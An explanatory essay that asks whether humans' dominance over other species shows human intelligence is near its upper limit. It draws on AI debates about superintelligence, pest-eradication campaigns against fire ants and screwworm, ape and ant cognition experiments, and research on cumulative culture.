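# Whether humans are near-optimal at manipulating the world: the argument from dominance over other species

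## The claim that humans are close to the best possible at controlling the world

Humans get their way against almost every other species, which can suggest that human thinking is close to the best possible. In a 2017 argument about artificial intelligence, the person who put this idea most plainly disagreed with it. Kaura (2017), in the blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, wrote that humans with a history of civilization are extremely competent against ants and most other rivals, and that "it's tempting to think that we are pretty close to optimal world-manipulators". Kaura rejects the idea because evolution never shaped the brain for efficient thought, and says it would be surprising to find humans anywhere near maximal competence.

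World manipulation here means bringing about chosen states of the physical and social world, such as a drained marsh or an election victory, through any mix of thought, tools, numbers and organization. Kaura distinguishes cognition (the skills of predicting and influencing the real world) from the physical means to carry out the resulting plans. Getting rid of an ants' nest, for example, requires knowing which compound kills ants and having a factory to make it.

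The post replied to two sceptics about superintelligence, a hypothetical mind that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. One was the technology writer Kevin Kelly, whose *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) disputed the assumption that intelligence can grow for ever. He argued that temperature, space, time and speed all have finite ranges, so reason presumably does too. People tend to place its limit as far above humans as humans are above ants, but Kelly asked, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" He suggested that humans might already be at the maximum, or only a little below it.

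The two passages describe opposite conclusions drawn from the gap between humans and ants. The people Kelly was criticizing thought the long climb from ant to human suggested a further climb above humans. Kaura's sentence describes someone tempted to think that the top must be near because humans beat ants so easily. Since people can draw both conclusions from the same gap, there is reason to doubt that the gap alone settles the question.

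Even if intelligence has a maximum, humans may not be near it. Speed has a maximum, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and no sprinter is close to it. Maciej Cegłowski made this reply in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, while laying out the premises of a case for alarm about AI that he then attacked. Someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster, but motorcycles later did. On this premise, intelligence probably has some natural limit, but there is no reason in advance to think humans are close to it. The smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and nobody knows how to find out.

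That leaves Kelly's question open. He asked for evidence that the limit lies above humans but, as Kaura noticed, gave none that it lies close to them. Human dominance over other animals is the obvious candidate for such evidence.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the inference runs as follows.

1. Humans dominate other species.
2. Human cognition is the cause of that dominance.
3. The degree of dominance tracks the degree of cognitive skill.
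4. Dominance as complete as this leaves little room above it.

Therefore human cognition is near the ceiling.

One party dominates another if it reliably gets its way when their aims conflict. Kaura's example is the tardigrade, a microscopic animal so hardy that it may survive extinction events that would wipe out humanity. Humans dominate tardigrades only in the sense that they would prevail in a conflict, since people can clear a square kilometre of tardigrades if they want to, and tardigrades cannot do the same to people.

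The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, states the first two premises together, almost in passing, when he says that humans became the dominant species through cognition rather than brute force. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions the second premise. She lists the possibility that human success does not come from individual intelligence as one of the gaps in the argument for existential risk from AI. If so, a machine with a better mind than any one person might gain less from it than people fear. The inference from dominance would also be weaker, because dominance achieved through accumulated knowledge and large numbers is not evidence of how good individual human brains are.

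The third premise, that more skill brings more control at every level of skill, is needed to infer how skilled a species is from how thoroughly it dominates others. If control instead arrived all at once at some threshold of ability, total dominance would show only that humans had crossed the threshold, not how far past it they had gone.

Premises 1 to 3 concern humans and the animals they dominate. Only premise 4 concerns anything more capable than humans, and the argument depends mostly on it. A reader can accept the other premises and deny premise 4 without contradiction, because a species with half the greatest possible ability to control the world would satisfy the others if it had no serious rival on its planet.

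The argument also moves from dominance, which is a matter of control, to a conclusion about thinking. Humans could be close to the best possible thinkers and still be far from the best possible controllers of the world if they were short of energy or materials.

### What "near the ceiling" could mean

The ceiling for a task is the best performance possible under stated constraints, and headroom is the distance between present human performance and that ceiling. Humans are near-optimal at a task if they have little headroom left, so the claim is meaningful only when the task is specified. In *Limits of Intelligence*, the philosopher Colin McGinn (2025) argues that humans have little headroom at checkers because a player can only get so good at the game, and that even an alien with godlike gifts could not be vastly better at it than a person.

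Whether humans are close to the best possible can also depend on how performance is measured. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) compares two measures of the same machine's performance, the percentage of answers it gets right and the average time it runs between failures. As the percentage approaches 100, the time between failures goes to infinity. A worker who is right in 99 per cent of cases therefore looks near-optimal on the first measure, with only one percentage point left to gain, but has unlimited room to improve on the second. A rival who is right in 99.99 per cent of cases fails a hundred times less often, and an even better rival is always conceivable.

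Chess ratings raise the same difficulty. On the Elo scale, the difference between two players' ratings predicts the expected score, and Ord points out that the rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. Each equal step in rating therefore multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. With the usual constants, and leaving draws aside, a player d points ahead has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, so a lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 and 800 points means 100 to 1. Progress in chess programs looks steady in Elo points but exponential in odds. McGinn guesses that humans have come about nine tenths of the way to the limit of intelligence, but it is unclear on what scale.

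A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb, and humans may think very well for living tissue under that constraint. *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?*, a post on human biases, presents a version of this view. Perfect probabilistic reasoning demands more computation than any brain could perform, and human mental shortcuts may come close to the best use of people's limited resources. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* discusses whether the laws of thermodynamics limit any intelligence made of neurons, and whether the human brain is already near that limit.

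Suppose the answer to both is yes. It would still say little about the best thinking that any physical system could do. A large data centre draws millions of times as much power as a brain, and nothing obliges its designers to use neurons. Ord lists several ceilings that a growing machine intelligence might hit, and they sit at different heights:

- the limits of intelligence itself, since even an optimal reasoner would need to run experiments and could lose a game stacked against it
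- the resources within reach, which for a long time to come means those of one star
- the kind of hardware, since the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows
- the kind of algorithm, since the best possible neural network may not be the best use of the same computing power
- the training data, which may lack whole areas of knowledge that nobody has put into words

He wrote the list with machines in mind, but neurons are a kind of hardware too. A brain could reach the limit of what neurons allow and still be far below what other hardware would allow.

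The most extreme upper limit assumes almost no constraints. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes a mathematical agent called AIXI, which by definition gets the highest possible average score across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems can only approach its performance. Humans do poorly by this standard because, as the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2017) observes in *superintelligence is a free lunch*, most possible problems are things people are terrible at, such as spotting the two pixels on a television screen that have the same colour. Hardly anyone would count that as a failure to control the world. Kaura, replying to both Hoel and Kelly, proposes counting only the problems that matter for influencing the world, whatever those turn out to be. That seems the right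 choice for this argument, though it replaces the mathematical definition with something less exact.

Genewein and colleagues do not expect machine intelligence to level off at or near human level, at least once many machines work together. Their reasons are mostly about hardware. More computing power makes a digital mind faster and gives it more working memory, and a copy of that mind keeps everything the original had learned. Human brains can't be expanded or copied in these ways, so their limits are a poor guide to the limits of machines.

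### One person or a civilization

The answer also depends on whether we consider an individual human or a civilization. Human civilization beats the ants, but a person who grew up with nobody to learn from would have no insecticide and no idea that it could exist. Kaura holds that no individual starting from scratch could have managed any of humanity's impressive feats of thought. Individuals are "pretty useless" on their own, in the post's words, but the civilization they make up is general enough to outsmart most competitors it has met.

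The argument has a problem whether it is about a single brain or a whole civilization. If it is about a single brain, civilization is evidence that more control is possible, because many people working together routinely do things that no one person can. If it is about civilization, humans do dominate other species, but their dominance is so complete because of libraries and supply chains as well as brains. People twenty thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today, but far less control over the world.

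Genewein and colleagues faced the problem of which humans to compare with when they tried to define superhuman AI. They put human-level AI at roughly the median individual. They set a much higher bar for superintelligence, which must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The date is necessary because human performance rises with better tools and textbooks. Without a cut-off, humans could equal any superintelligence by first building one and then asking it. For the same reason, a claim that humans are near the ceiling needs to specify a date for the technology they use.

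### Other routes to the same conclusion

People who think humans are close to the best possible seldom argue from human dominance over other species such as ants. McGinn argues from the claim that there is only a finite amount to know. He says that once a thinker has the rules of logic, there is no more logic to be good at, and he believes that physics, biology and morality are heading the same way, with most of the big discoveries already made. In the same essay, he concedes that humans are far from having grasped the whole truth, which is hard to reconcile with the nine-tenths figure.

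McGinn lists mathematics among the subjects where people already know so much, but recent results make that claim look weaker. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups, both produced by AI runs in 2026. McGinn could answer that theorems like these only add detail to a subject whose outline was already known. That may be true, but control over the world depends heavily on such details. Physicists have had the equations of fluid flow since the nineteenth century, for example, and still can't control the weather.

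A more common argument for the claim appeals to evolution. James Miles (2024), in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, argues that natural selection stops rewarding intelligence once culture holds large groups together, so no species anywhere will evolve past the human level. A looser version is the intuition that it is foolish to try to improve on anything evolution has built, which Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) call the "wisdom of nature" in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*. Hoel argues that a mind that gets better at one kind of problem gets worse at others, so no mind can be best at everything. The remaining argument is universality, the idea that a human with enough time and external memory could learn anything that any mind could learn, even if a machine might think faster and remember more.

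## How far human dominance over other animals extends

The argument starts from the claim that humans dominate other species, and the evidence for this is strong for large land animals. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* (2024) reports that livestock farming occupies more than a quarter of the world's land surface, and *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships* reports that a third of all arable land grows feed for farm animals. Humans together weigh about 390 million tonnes and their livestock about 630 million, while all wild land mammals together weigh about 20 million.

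Those weights come from a 2023 estimate that other ecologists dispute. Santini and colleagues extrapolated from local population densities and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 wild species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, who made the original estimate, answered in *Reply to Santini et al* (2024) that ten species account for about 85 per cent of that mass and that the method gives population sizes far above the scientific consensus. The dispute hardly matters here, since even 55 million tonnes is less than a tenth of the weight of livestock.

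A widely cited comparison holds that humans raised the biomass of large land mammals, including humans, from about 0.04 to 0.17 billion tonnes of carbon. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that the lower figure is very uncertain because it describes herds that disappeared thousands of years ago. If those herds were bigger than the comparison assumes, people have added less to the total and mostly replaced wild animals with cattle. In either case, farmers now determine which species make up most of the large animals on land.

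Extinctions are further evidence of human dominance. In 2019 IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, counted at least 680 vertebrate species that people had driven to extinction since the sixteenth century. Local losses can be much more severe. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* (2025) added up the body weights of the medium-sized and large mammal species at each of 73 sites in the Caatinga, a dry forest region of Brazil. The total was about 390 kilograms per site for the species that models place there in the past, and about 90 kilograms for the species still present.

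Extinctions are weaker evidence of dominance than they seem. Dominance means getting one's way, and hardly anyone intended these losses. Wiping out a population also takes less skill than keeping it at a chosen size. In Central Africa, people ate about 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, which *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* compares with an estimated 2 million tonnes of mammals in the region's forests in 2000. Many of the hunters' communities depend on this meat and need the animals to last, but nobody has managed to ensure that they do.

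### Ants and tardigrades

The human lead in weight disappears when the comparison includes smaller animals. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (2023), Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues estimate that all land arthropods (insects, mites, spiders and their relatives) have a dry weight of about 300 million tonnes, similar to that of humanity and its livestock. Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or roughly 2.5 million for each person. By their estimate, ants outweigh all wild birds and mammals combined and weigh about a fifth as much as humanity.

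The ant count is rough. Fayle and Klimes (2022) explain in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* that it is scaled up from leaf-litter samples covering only about 26,800 square metres. Even so, ants live in every land biome outside the polar regions, which Fayle and Klimes attribute to colony life, partnerships with many other organisms, and bodies and diets that evolve easily. If success means being numerous and widespread, ants have succeeded without anything like human thought.

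Abundance is different from dominance. An ant colony can't stop a builder from putting a house where its nest is. Ants remain abundant partly because people seldom want to be rid of them, and Kaura allows for this in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* by saying that humans can outsmart most competitors "if we actually want to". The tardigrade example is also limited to one square kilometre. People could probably sterilize that much ground, but they would have to keep doing it because wind carries dormant tardigrades. Clearing a continent would be much harder, and people have attempted pest control at roughly that scale.

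### The campaign against the fire ant

The red imported fire ant (*Solenopsis invicta*), a South American species with a painful sting, reached Mobile, Alabama, by cargo ship in about 1933. By 1953 it had spread to ten southern states, largely in the turf and ornamental plants that landscapers bought for new houses (Wylie, Wills and colleagues, 2026, *How hitchhiking by fire ants, Solenopsis invicta*). In 1957 Congress voted for a joint federal and state programme against it.

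The programme began by scattering heptachlor and dieldrin, long-lasting poisons that proved costly and damaging. In 1962 it switched to bait containing the insecticide mirex. Bait has to kill slowly, because worker ants must survive long enough to carry it home and feed it to the queen. According to Williams's *The Development of Toxic Baits*, US Department of Agriculture scientists required a poison to kill fewer than 15 per cent of the ants after one day and more than 85 per cent after fourteen, across at least a tenfold range of doses. The department evaluated 7,110 substances between 1958 and 1981, and two of them reached the market.

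Crews treated more than 140 million acres with mirex between 1962 and 1978 to control fire ants. The campaign made some local gains, and Georgia pushed the ants back to its southwestern corner. The Environmental Protection Agency cancelled mirex's registration in 1978, after evidence accumulated that it might cause cancer, persisted in the environment and harmed animals in estuaries. The magazine Nautilus reports that the campaign cost close to $200 million and that the ants nearly doubled their range. The biologist E. O. Wilson called it the "Vietnam of entomology". Today the species infests more than 140 million hectares in 15 states.

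The campaign failed for several reasons, none of which depended on the fire ants' intelligence. Baits generally kill 80 to 90 per cent of colonies, according to entomologists at Oklahoma State University, and a colony with many queens survives unless every queen dies. Wylie and colleagues cite a single mound with nearly 700 queens. If a treatment kills nine colonies in ten, a tenfold regrowth before the next treatment restores the original number. New queens also fly in from untreated land. The bait also kills native ants that compete with fire ants, so the University of Tennessee warns that an area can end up more heavily infested than before within a year or two of the last treatment.

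People disagreed about whether to get rid of fire ants, which eat ticks and crop pests. The Texas Observer (1976) described a Louisiana study in which mirex killed most of the fire ants in one area, and sugarcane borers then came back and caused crop losses of 69 per cent. Later programmes mostly gave up on eradication. USDA-ARS's *Areawide Fire Ant Suppression Final Report* (2010) describes a five-state project that used baits and the ants' natural enemies to keep numbers down.

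Australia has had better results against the same species. Wylie and colleagues, who work for its eradication programme, count nine separate incursions since 2001 and eight eradications. At Port Botany in New South Wales, inspectors discovered the ants in 2014 and found the last nest that December. The remaining incursion, in Brisbane, now covers about 830,000 hectares after a quarter of a century of eradication work. Since the species was the same in all nine cases, the outcome seems to have depended mostly on how far the ants had spread before people reacted. Trade makes a large infestation harder to eradicate, because trucks carrying soil, hay and potted plants take queens past the treated zone. Between 2007 and 2023, 53 of the 455 nurseries in the infested area recorded fire ants.

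### The campaign against the screwworm

The United States kept another insect, the New World screwworm, under control for decades. This fly lays its eggs in the wounds of living animals. The larvae eat the surrounding flesh, and an untreated infestation usually kills the animal. *The Fall and Rise of Screwworm* (Potter, 2026) cites a 1935 survey that found more than 1.2 million infestations and 180,000 dead livestock in Texas alone.

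The female fly mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male, her eggs never hatch. Edward Knipling, the USDA entomologist who proposed exploiting this weakness, published the arithmetic in 1955. Suppose an area holds a million wild females and a million wild males, the population would otherwise stay stable, and aircraft drop two million sterile males in every generation.

| Generation | Wild females | Sterile males per wild male | Females with a fertile mate |
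|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 1 in 3 |
| 2 | 333,333 | 6 | 1 in 7 |
| 3 | 47,619 | 42 | 1 in 43 |
| 4 | 1,107 | about 1,800 | about 1 in 1,800 |
| 5 | fewer than 1 | | |

Releasing the same number of sterile animals each time becomes more effective as the wild population they compete with shrinks. Poisoning becomes less cost-effective as the population shrinks, because a hectare with one nest costs as much to treat as a hectare with fifty.

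The method also fails if too few sterile males are released. A wild population that would multiply by R each generation if left alone shrinks only while sterile males outnumber wild ones by more than R − 1 to one. For a population that can grow fivefold, the ratio must be above four to one. Below that ratio, the wild population grows, so a release of the same size has less effect the next month.

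The United States declared the screwworm fly eradicated in 1966, although infestations recurred until the 1980s. The campaign then moved south through Mexico and Central America. From the early 2000s a joint US-Panamanian organization, COPEG, dropped millions of sterile flies every week over the Darién Gap, the neck of land between Panama and Colombia, which was narrow enough to maintain as a barrier. The species survived in South America throughout.

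The line failed in about 2023. According to Reuters' *How the US was left exposed to the flesh-eating screwworm* (2026), COPEG was making 20 million flies a week and decided that April to make 100 million. Its plant reached that output 19 months later, the same month Mexico confirmed its first cases. Elections in Mexico and the United States, late funding and friction between the two governments delayed further plants. Mexico opened one in June 2026, and the United States expects to open its own in spring 2027. Output is now about 150 million flies a week, but experts recommend 500 million. In *Flesh-eating screwworm has reached the US*, Saltman (2026) attributes the screwworm's return to organized crime.

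By October 2026, Mexico and Central America had reported more than 209,400 screwworm cases in animals and 2,850 in humans (Gibbs 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*). The first US case of the outbreak was a calf in Texas on 3 June, and the US count reached 128 by 12 November (Kite 2026, *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*). Cases kept rising that month in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona (Scott 2026, *More New World screwworm cases are detected in Texas, New Mexico*), and sterile flies remained in short supply (Davies 2026, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest*). Those numbers are tiny compared with the 1935 survey, so the earlier victory over screwworm has mostly held in the United States so far.

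The fly's mating habits and the geography of Panama made the victory possible. It was reversed largely because the governments involved did not produce enough flies in time, even though officials knew what worked and roughly how many flies they needed.

### The emus

In 1932 farmers in Western Australia asked for military help against some 20,000 emus that were ruining their wheat. The army sent Major G. P. W. Meredith with two soldiers, two machine guns and 10,000 rounds. The birds scattered when the shooting began, and estimates of the number killed in the first attempt range from about 50 to 500. After a second attempt Meredith reported 986 kills from 9,860 rounds, and the government stopped using machine guns against the emus.

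Maciej Cegłowski uses the story in a 2016 talk to argue against fear of superintelligence. He reasons that the soldiers were much cleverer than the emus and had machine guns but still lost, so a large lead in intelligence does not guarantee control over a creature that will not cooperate.

I would not count Australia's 1932 Emu War alongside the fire ants as evidence of the limits of human dominance, because the effort was so small. Three soldiers with two guns spent a few weeks on it, and their method was wrong for birds that scatter. Paying hunters a bounty worked better, and they claimed 57,034 emus in six months of 1934.

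### Direct contests

Governments have run campaigns against entire pest populations. Experimenters have also given people and animals the same task, and the people did not always do better.

One such task is moving an awkward load through a tight space. As *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* explains, longhorn crazy ants carry small items alone and large ones in teams, so a puzzle of this kind can test both individuals and groups. In a PNAS paper, Dreyer and colleagues had ants and people manoeuvre a T-shaped object through three chambers joined by two narrow slits, with mazes scaled to each species. They tested single ants, teams of about 7 and teams of about 80 against single people, groups of 6 to 9 and groups of 26. Experimenters can make ants want such an object by making it smell of food. In an earlier study, *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered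 environments*, they left a silicone ring overnight in a bag of cat food.

People working alone easily outperformed ants working alone. But larger teams of ants did better than smaller ones, because a large team keeps moving in one direction and slides along walls instead of reversing at every obstacle. Groups of people did no better than people working alone. When the experimenters barred them from speaking or gesturing and had them wear masks and sunglasses, the groups did worse than people working alone, and sometimes worse than the large ant teams.

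Restricting communication made the contest unfair to people, because it took away the main thing they use to work together, while the ants could still feel each other pulling on the load. But that doesn't explain why groups that could talk did no better than one person working alone.

A young chimpanzee has outperformed university students on a test of memory. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) taught chimpanzees at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. They then showed five numerals for a fraction of a second before covering them with white squares, which the chimpanzees had to touch in the order of the hidden numerals. The young chimpanzee, Ayumu, got about 80 per cent of trials right whether the numerals stayed up for 650 milliseconds or 210. The students matched him at 650 milliseconds but fell to about 40 per cent at 210.

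The chimpanzee Ayumu had practised far more than the students had. Two people reached his level after extended practice (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), and so did trained students in another study (Cook and Wilson, 2010). The experiment therefore shows a trained chimpanzee beating untrained humans, but it is poor evidence that chimpanzees have better memories.

Martin and colleagues (2014) tested strategy with versions of matching pennies. Two players each choose left or right without seeing the other's choice. One wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. Game theory prescribes an equilibrium, a mix of choices that leaves neither player anything to gain by switching. The equilibrium mix can be hard to see. Suppose a match on the left pays the matcher 3 and a match on the right pays 1, while the other player always wins the same amount. At equilibrium, the other player should choose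 left only a quarter of the time. The matcher then averages 3 × ¼ from choosing left and 1 × ¾ from choosing right, which are equal, so the matcher gains nothing by favouring either side. The matcher should still choose left half the time.

Six chimpanzees, in three mother-and-offspring pairs, came closer to the equilibrium rates in a competitive game than human players did. The comparison is limited because each species played only against its own members, so no chimpanzee beat a person. The chimpanzees were also playing against relatives and had long experience with touchscreen tasks. Finally, equilibrium play is only the safest strategy, and a player can win more by departing from it when an opponent has predictable habits.

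Even if the chimpanzees' advantage in both tasks is real, it gives them no control over people. Ayumu was tested in a laboratory that humans built, and humans gave him his rewards and decided when he ate. A species can be worse at particular mental skills and still dominate, so it is risky to infer its level of skill from its dominance.

### The form of the premise that survives

The unqualified claim that humans dominate other species is too strong. Organized groups of people with tools can defeat nearly any animal population in a place they choose, if they are willing to keep paying for it. They can do this across whole continents when the animals are large and breed slowly, but they often fail beyond the local scale when the animal is small, breeds fast and has already spread. People could clear the screwworm from half a continent only because it had an unusual weakness.

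This weaker premise still makes humans unlike any other species, but it gives less support to the claim that they are close to the best possible. That argument relied on dominance so complete that it left little room for improvement. The failures give some idea of how much room there is. Humans would have manipulated the world better if they had removed fire ants from Alabama without poisoning its estuaries, or built the fly plants in 2023, which needed no new science.

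## Whether individual intelligence explains human dominance

Premises 2 and 3 hold that human cognition causes human dominance, and that the cleverer a species is, the more it dominates. If that were a general rule, clever animals should control less clever ones elsewhere in nature. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, looks for other cases but finds no pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area controls the local ecosystem, though its author claims no expertise. Chimpanzees, for example, live alongside leopards and are presumably cleverer, but they don't control leopards, and leopards sometimes kill them.

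That leaves humans as the only case, which is consistent with many different relationships between intelligence and control. Control might rise steadily with intelligence, and the chimpanzee's lead in intelligence over the leopard might be too small to make up for the leopard's teeth and claws. Or control might come mostly from crossing some threshold of ability, the explanation the post leans towards. Readers' suggestions for the threshold included making better weapons than other animals have and storing food, and several proposed the ability to accumulate knowledge over generations.

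Two extinct human species don't fit premise 3 well, if brain size is any guide to skill. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports an average brain volume of 1,415 millilitres for 25 adult Neanderthals, about the same as people today, yet Neanderthals died out around 40,000 years ago. *Homo floresiensis*, which was about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of only about 430 millilitres, similar to a great ape's, but still made sophisticated tools, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Brain volume is a crude measure of intelligence, so these cases weaken the premise without refuting it.

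### How cumulative culture works

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the best-known alternative explanation in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that humans owe their success to cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Chimpanzees also have traditions and sometimes teach each other, but they rarely build on what earlier generations did. *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports no evidence that this build-up has gone beyond three-part tools in chimpanzees.

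In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) illustrate the process with a bow. A small random change to a fairly good bow has about an even chance of improving it, while a large change nearly always makes it worse. A hunter can therefore improve a bow in small steps, but can take only a limited number of them in one lifetime. Younger hunters who copy the finished bow can start from where that hunter stopped instead of starting again.

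People who copy a bow don't need to understand why it works. Someone might copy the shape from the best bowyer in the village and the sinew plaiting from the best hunter in the next one. The new bow could be better than either of theirs, even though nobody invented anything.

Inuit hunters in West Greenland developed the kayak keel partly by accident. They couldn't shoot from a kayak because it veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer fixed a wooden plate to his stern to imitate the rudder on European ships, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him anyway. They were embarrassed by their crude versions and hid them below the waterline, where the plates happened to keep the kayak steady enough to shoot from. Fifty years of small improvements produced the modern keel.

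The psychologist Steven Pinker and others give individual reasoning a larger role. In their view, people work out how to make traps and poisons by understanding cause and effect, and learning from each other mainly spreads the effort of discovery across more people. Boyd and his co-authors reply that copying can't help a population if saving effort is its only benefit. Suppose the right behaviour brings a benefit b and working it out takes effort c, so a person who works it out gains b − c. A copier avoids that effort but gets the behaviour right only with probability q, for an average gain of bq. While copiers are rare, q is close to 1 and they gain more. As copiers spread, more of them copy from other copiers, whose information may be out of date, and q falls. Copying stops spreading when bq = b − c, so the average gain is then the same as in a population where nobody copies.

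Culture raises people's average fitness only if it helps them produce better behaviour. They can do this by copying only when a problem is hard to solve alone, by choosing successful people to copy, or by improving what they copied. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, conclude that many people of fairly weak intelligence can produce far more sophisticated techniques than any genius could, by inventing and selecting over generations.

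Individual cleverness can even be harmful. Bitter manioc, a starchy root, contains cyanide, which cooks remove by long leaching and toasting. A shortened procedure can leave too little cyanide to taste but enough to cause serious illness over the years, so a cook who experimented with skipping steps would notice nothing wrong. Following the full traditional procedure would keep cooks healthy even if they didn't understand why it worked.

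### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested whether humans are more intelligent than apes in general or are specially equipped to learn from each other. If the difference is general, young children should beat apes at every kind of problem, whereas a special ability to learn from others should give them an advantage mainly in social tasks. The study compared 105 German children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each child or ape spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, and the social tasks involved communication, learning from a demonstration, and following other individuals' gaze and intentions.

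| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, although each did better on some of them. On the social tasks, the children scored about twice as high as either ape species. The difference was largest in learning from a demonstration, the skill most important to cumulative culture.

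In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* (2008), the primatologists de Waal, Boesch and Horner objected that the social tasks were unfair to apes. The demonstrators were human, so only the children learned from their own species. The children also sat with a parent and heard spoken instructions, while the apes were alone behind a barrier. Herrmann and her co-authors answered that the parent and the instructions should have helped with the physical tasks too. They added that the apes had been bolder than the children around unfamiliar people and objects, and that the only study to compare human and ape demonstrators directly had found no difference.

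They also conceded that apes are skilled social learners who often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, so the score of 10 per cent may partly reflect that preference. But a species that prefers its own solutions will accumulate less knowledge than one that copies faithfully.

The test is less informative about physical reasoning. Herrmann's team chose toddlers because schooling had not yet affected them, but the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and the toddlers' brains had much more growing to do. Equal scores at those ages don't show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees would be equal without culture. The children also did better on the three causal tasks that did not involve handling a tool. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans' special ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would make individual reasoning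 more important than it is in their preferred explanation.

### Explorers who starved where others lived well

Sir John Franklin's expedition left Britain in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage, with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and all 129 men died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik Inuit, whose name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", had lived on the island for centuries.

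The Netsilik needed a great deal of knowledge to live in the Arctic. They made their best parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness, and the women who sewed them made needle holes narrower than the thread. To hunt seals in winter, men had to find breathing holes under the snow and lay a piece of down across each one. They waited, sometimes for hours, until the down moved, then struck with a harpoon whose detachable head was tied to a line. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue that Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Netsilik but could not work all this out in two years.

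Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903, and asked the Netsilik to teach him. His crew learned to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dog sleds, and then completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

Other factors may have contributed to the failure of Franklin's expedition. Lead from tinned food may have weakened his men, and the Inuit of that region lived in small groups, so even expert hunters might have struggled to feed 129 people in one place. The Burke and Wills expedition across Australia in 1860, another standard example, is also hard to interpret. The explorers ran out of food at Cooper's Creek, where the local Yandruwandha people were thriving and gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo. But the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* also blames poor leadership and bad planning. Such cases show that intelligent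 adults can fail to invent a way of life in time to save themselves, but not how much a healthy, well-led group could invent in a decade.

### Lost technology in Greenland and Tasmania

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test, because the same people lived with and without part of their culture. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, whose possessions were by custom buried with them. Explorers who visited in 1853 and 1861 found no kayaks, bows or fishing spears. The Polar Inuit could no longer hunt caribou, and caught few of the plentiful char in their streams. They remembered the lost tools but could not work out how to make them. When migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back in about 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population began to grow. Boyd and colleagues infer that the Polar Inuit had needed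 the tools for 40 years but had been unable to reinvent them.

Tasmania is a more famous but more doubtful case. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia about 12,000 to 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reports that when Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Bone tools dwindled in Tasmania and vanished about 3,500 years ago. Henrich argued that isolation left too few people to preserve difficult skills.

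In his model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person. The typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies vary with a spread β, and a few learners surpass their teacher. More learners mean a better chance of such a success. With N learners, and with errors that follow the distribution Henrich chose, average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

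Skill grows if this is positive and decays if it is negative. A skill with α eight times β survives only if at least about 1,700 people are learning from each other. If α is nine times β, the minimum is about 4,500 people. The isolated Tasmanians numbered several thousand, so under this model they could have kept easy skills and lost hard ones.

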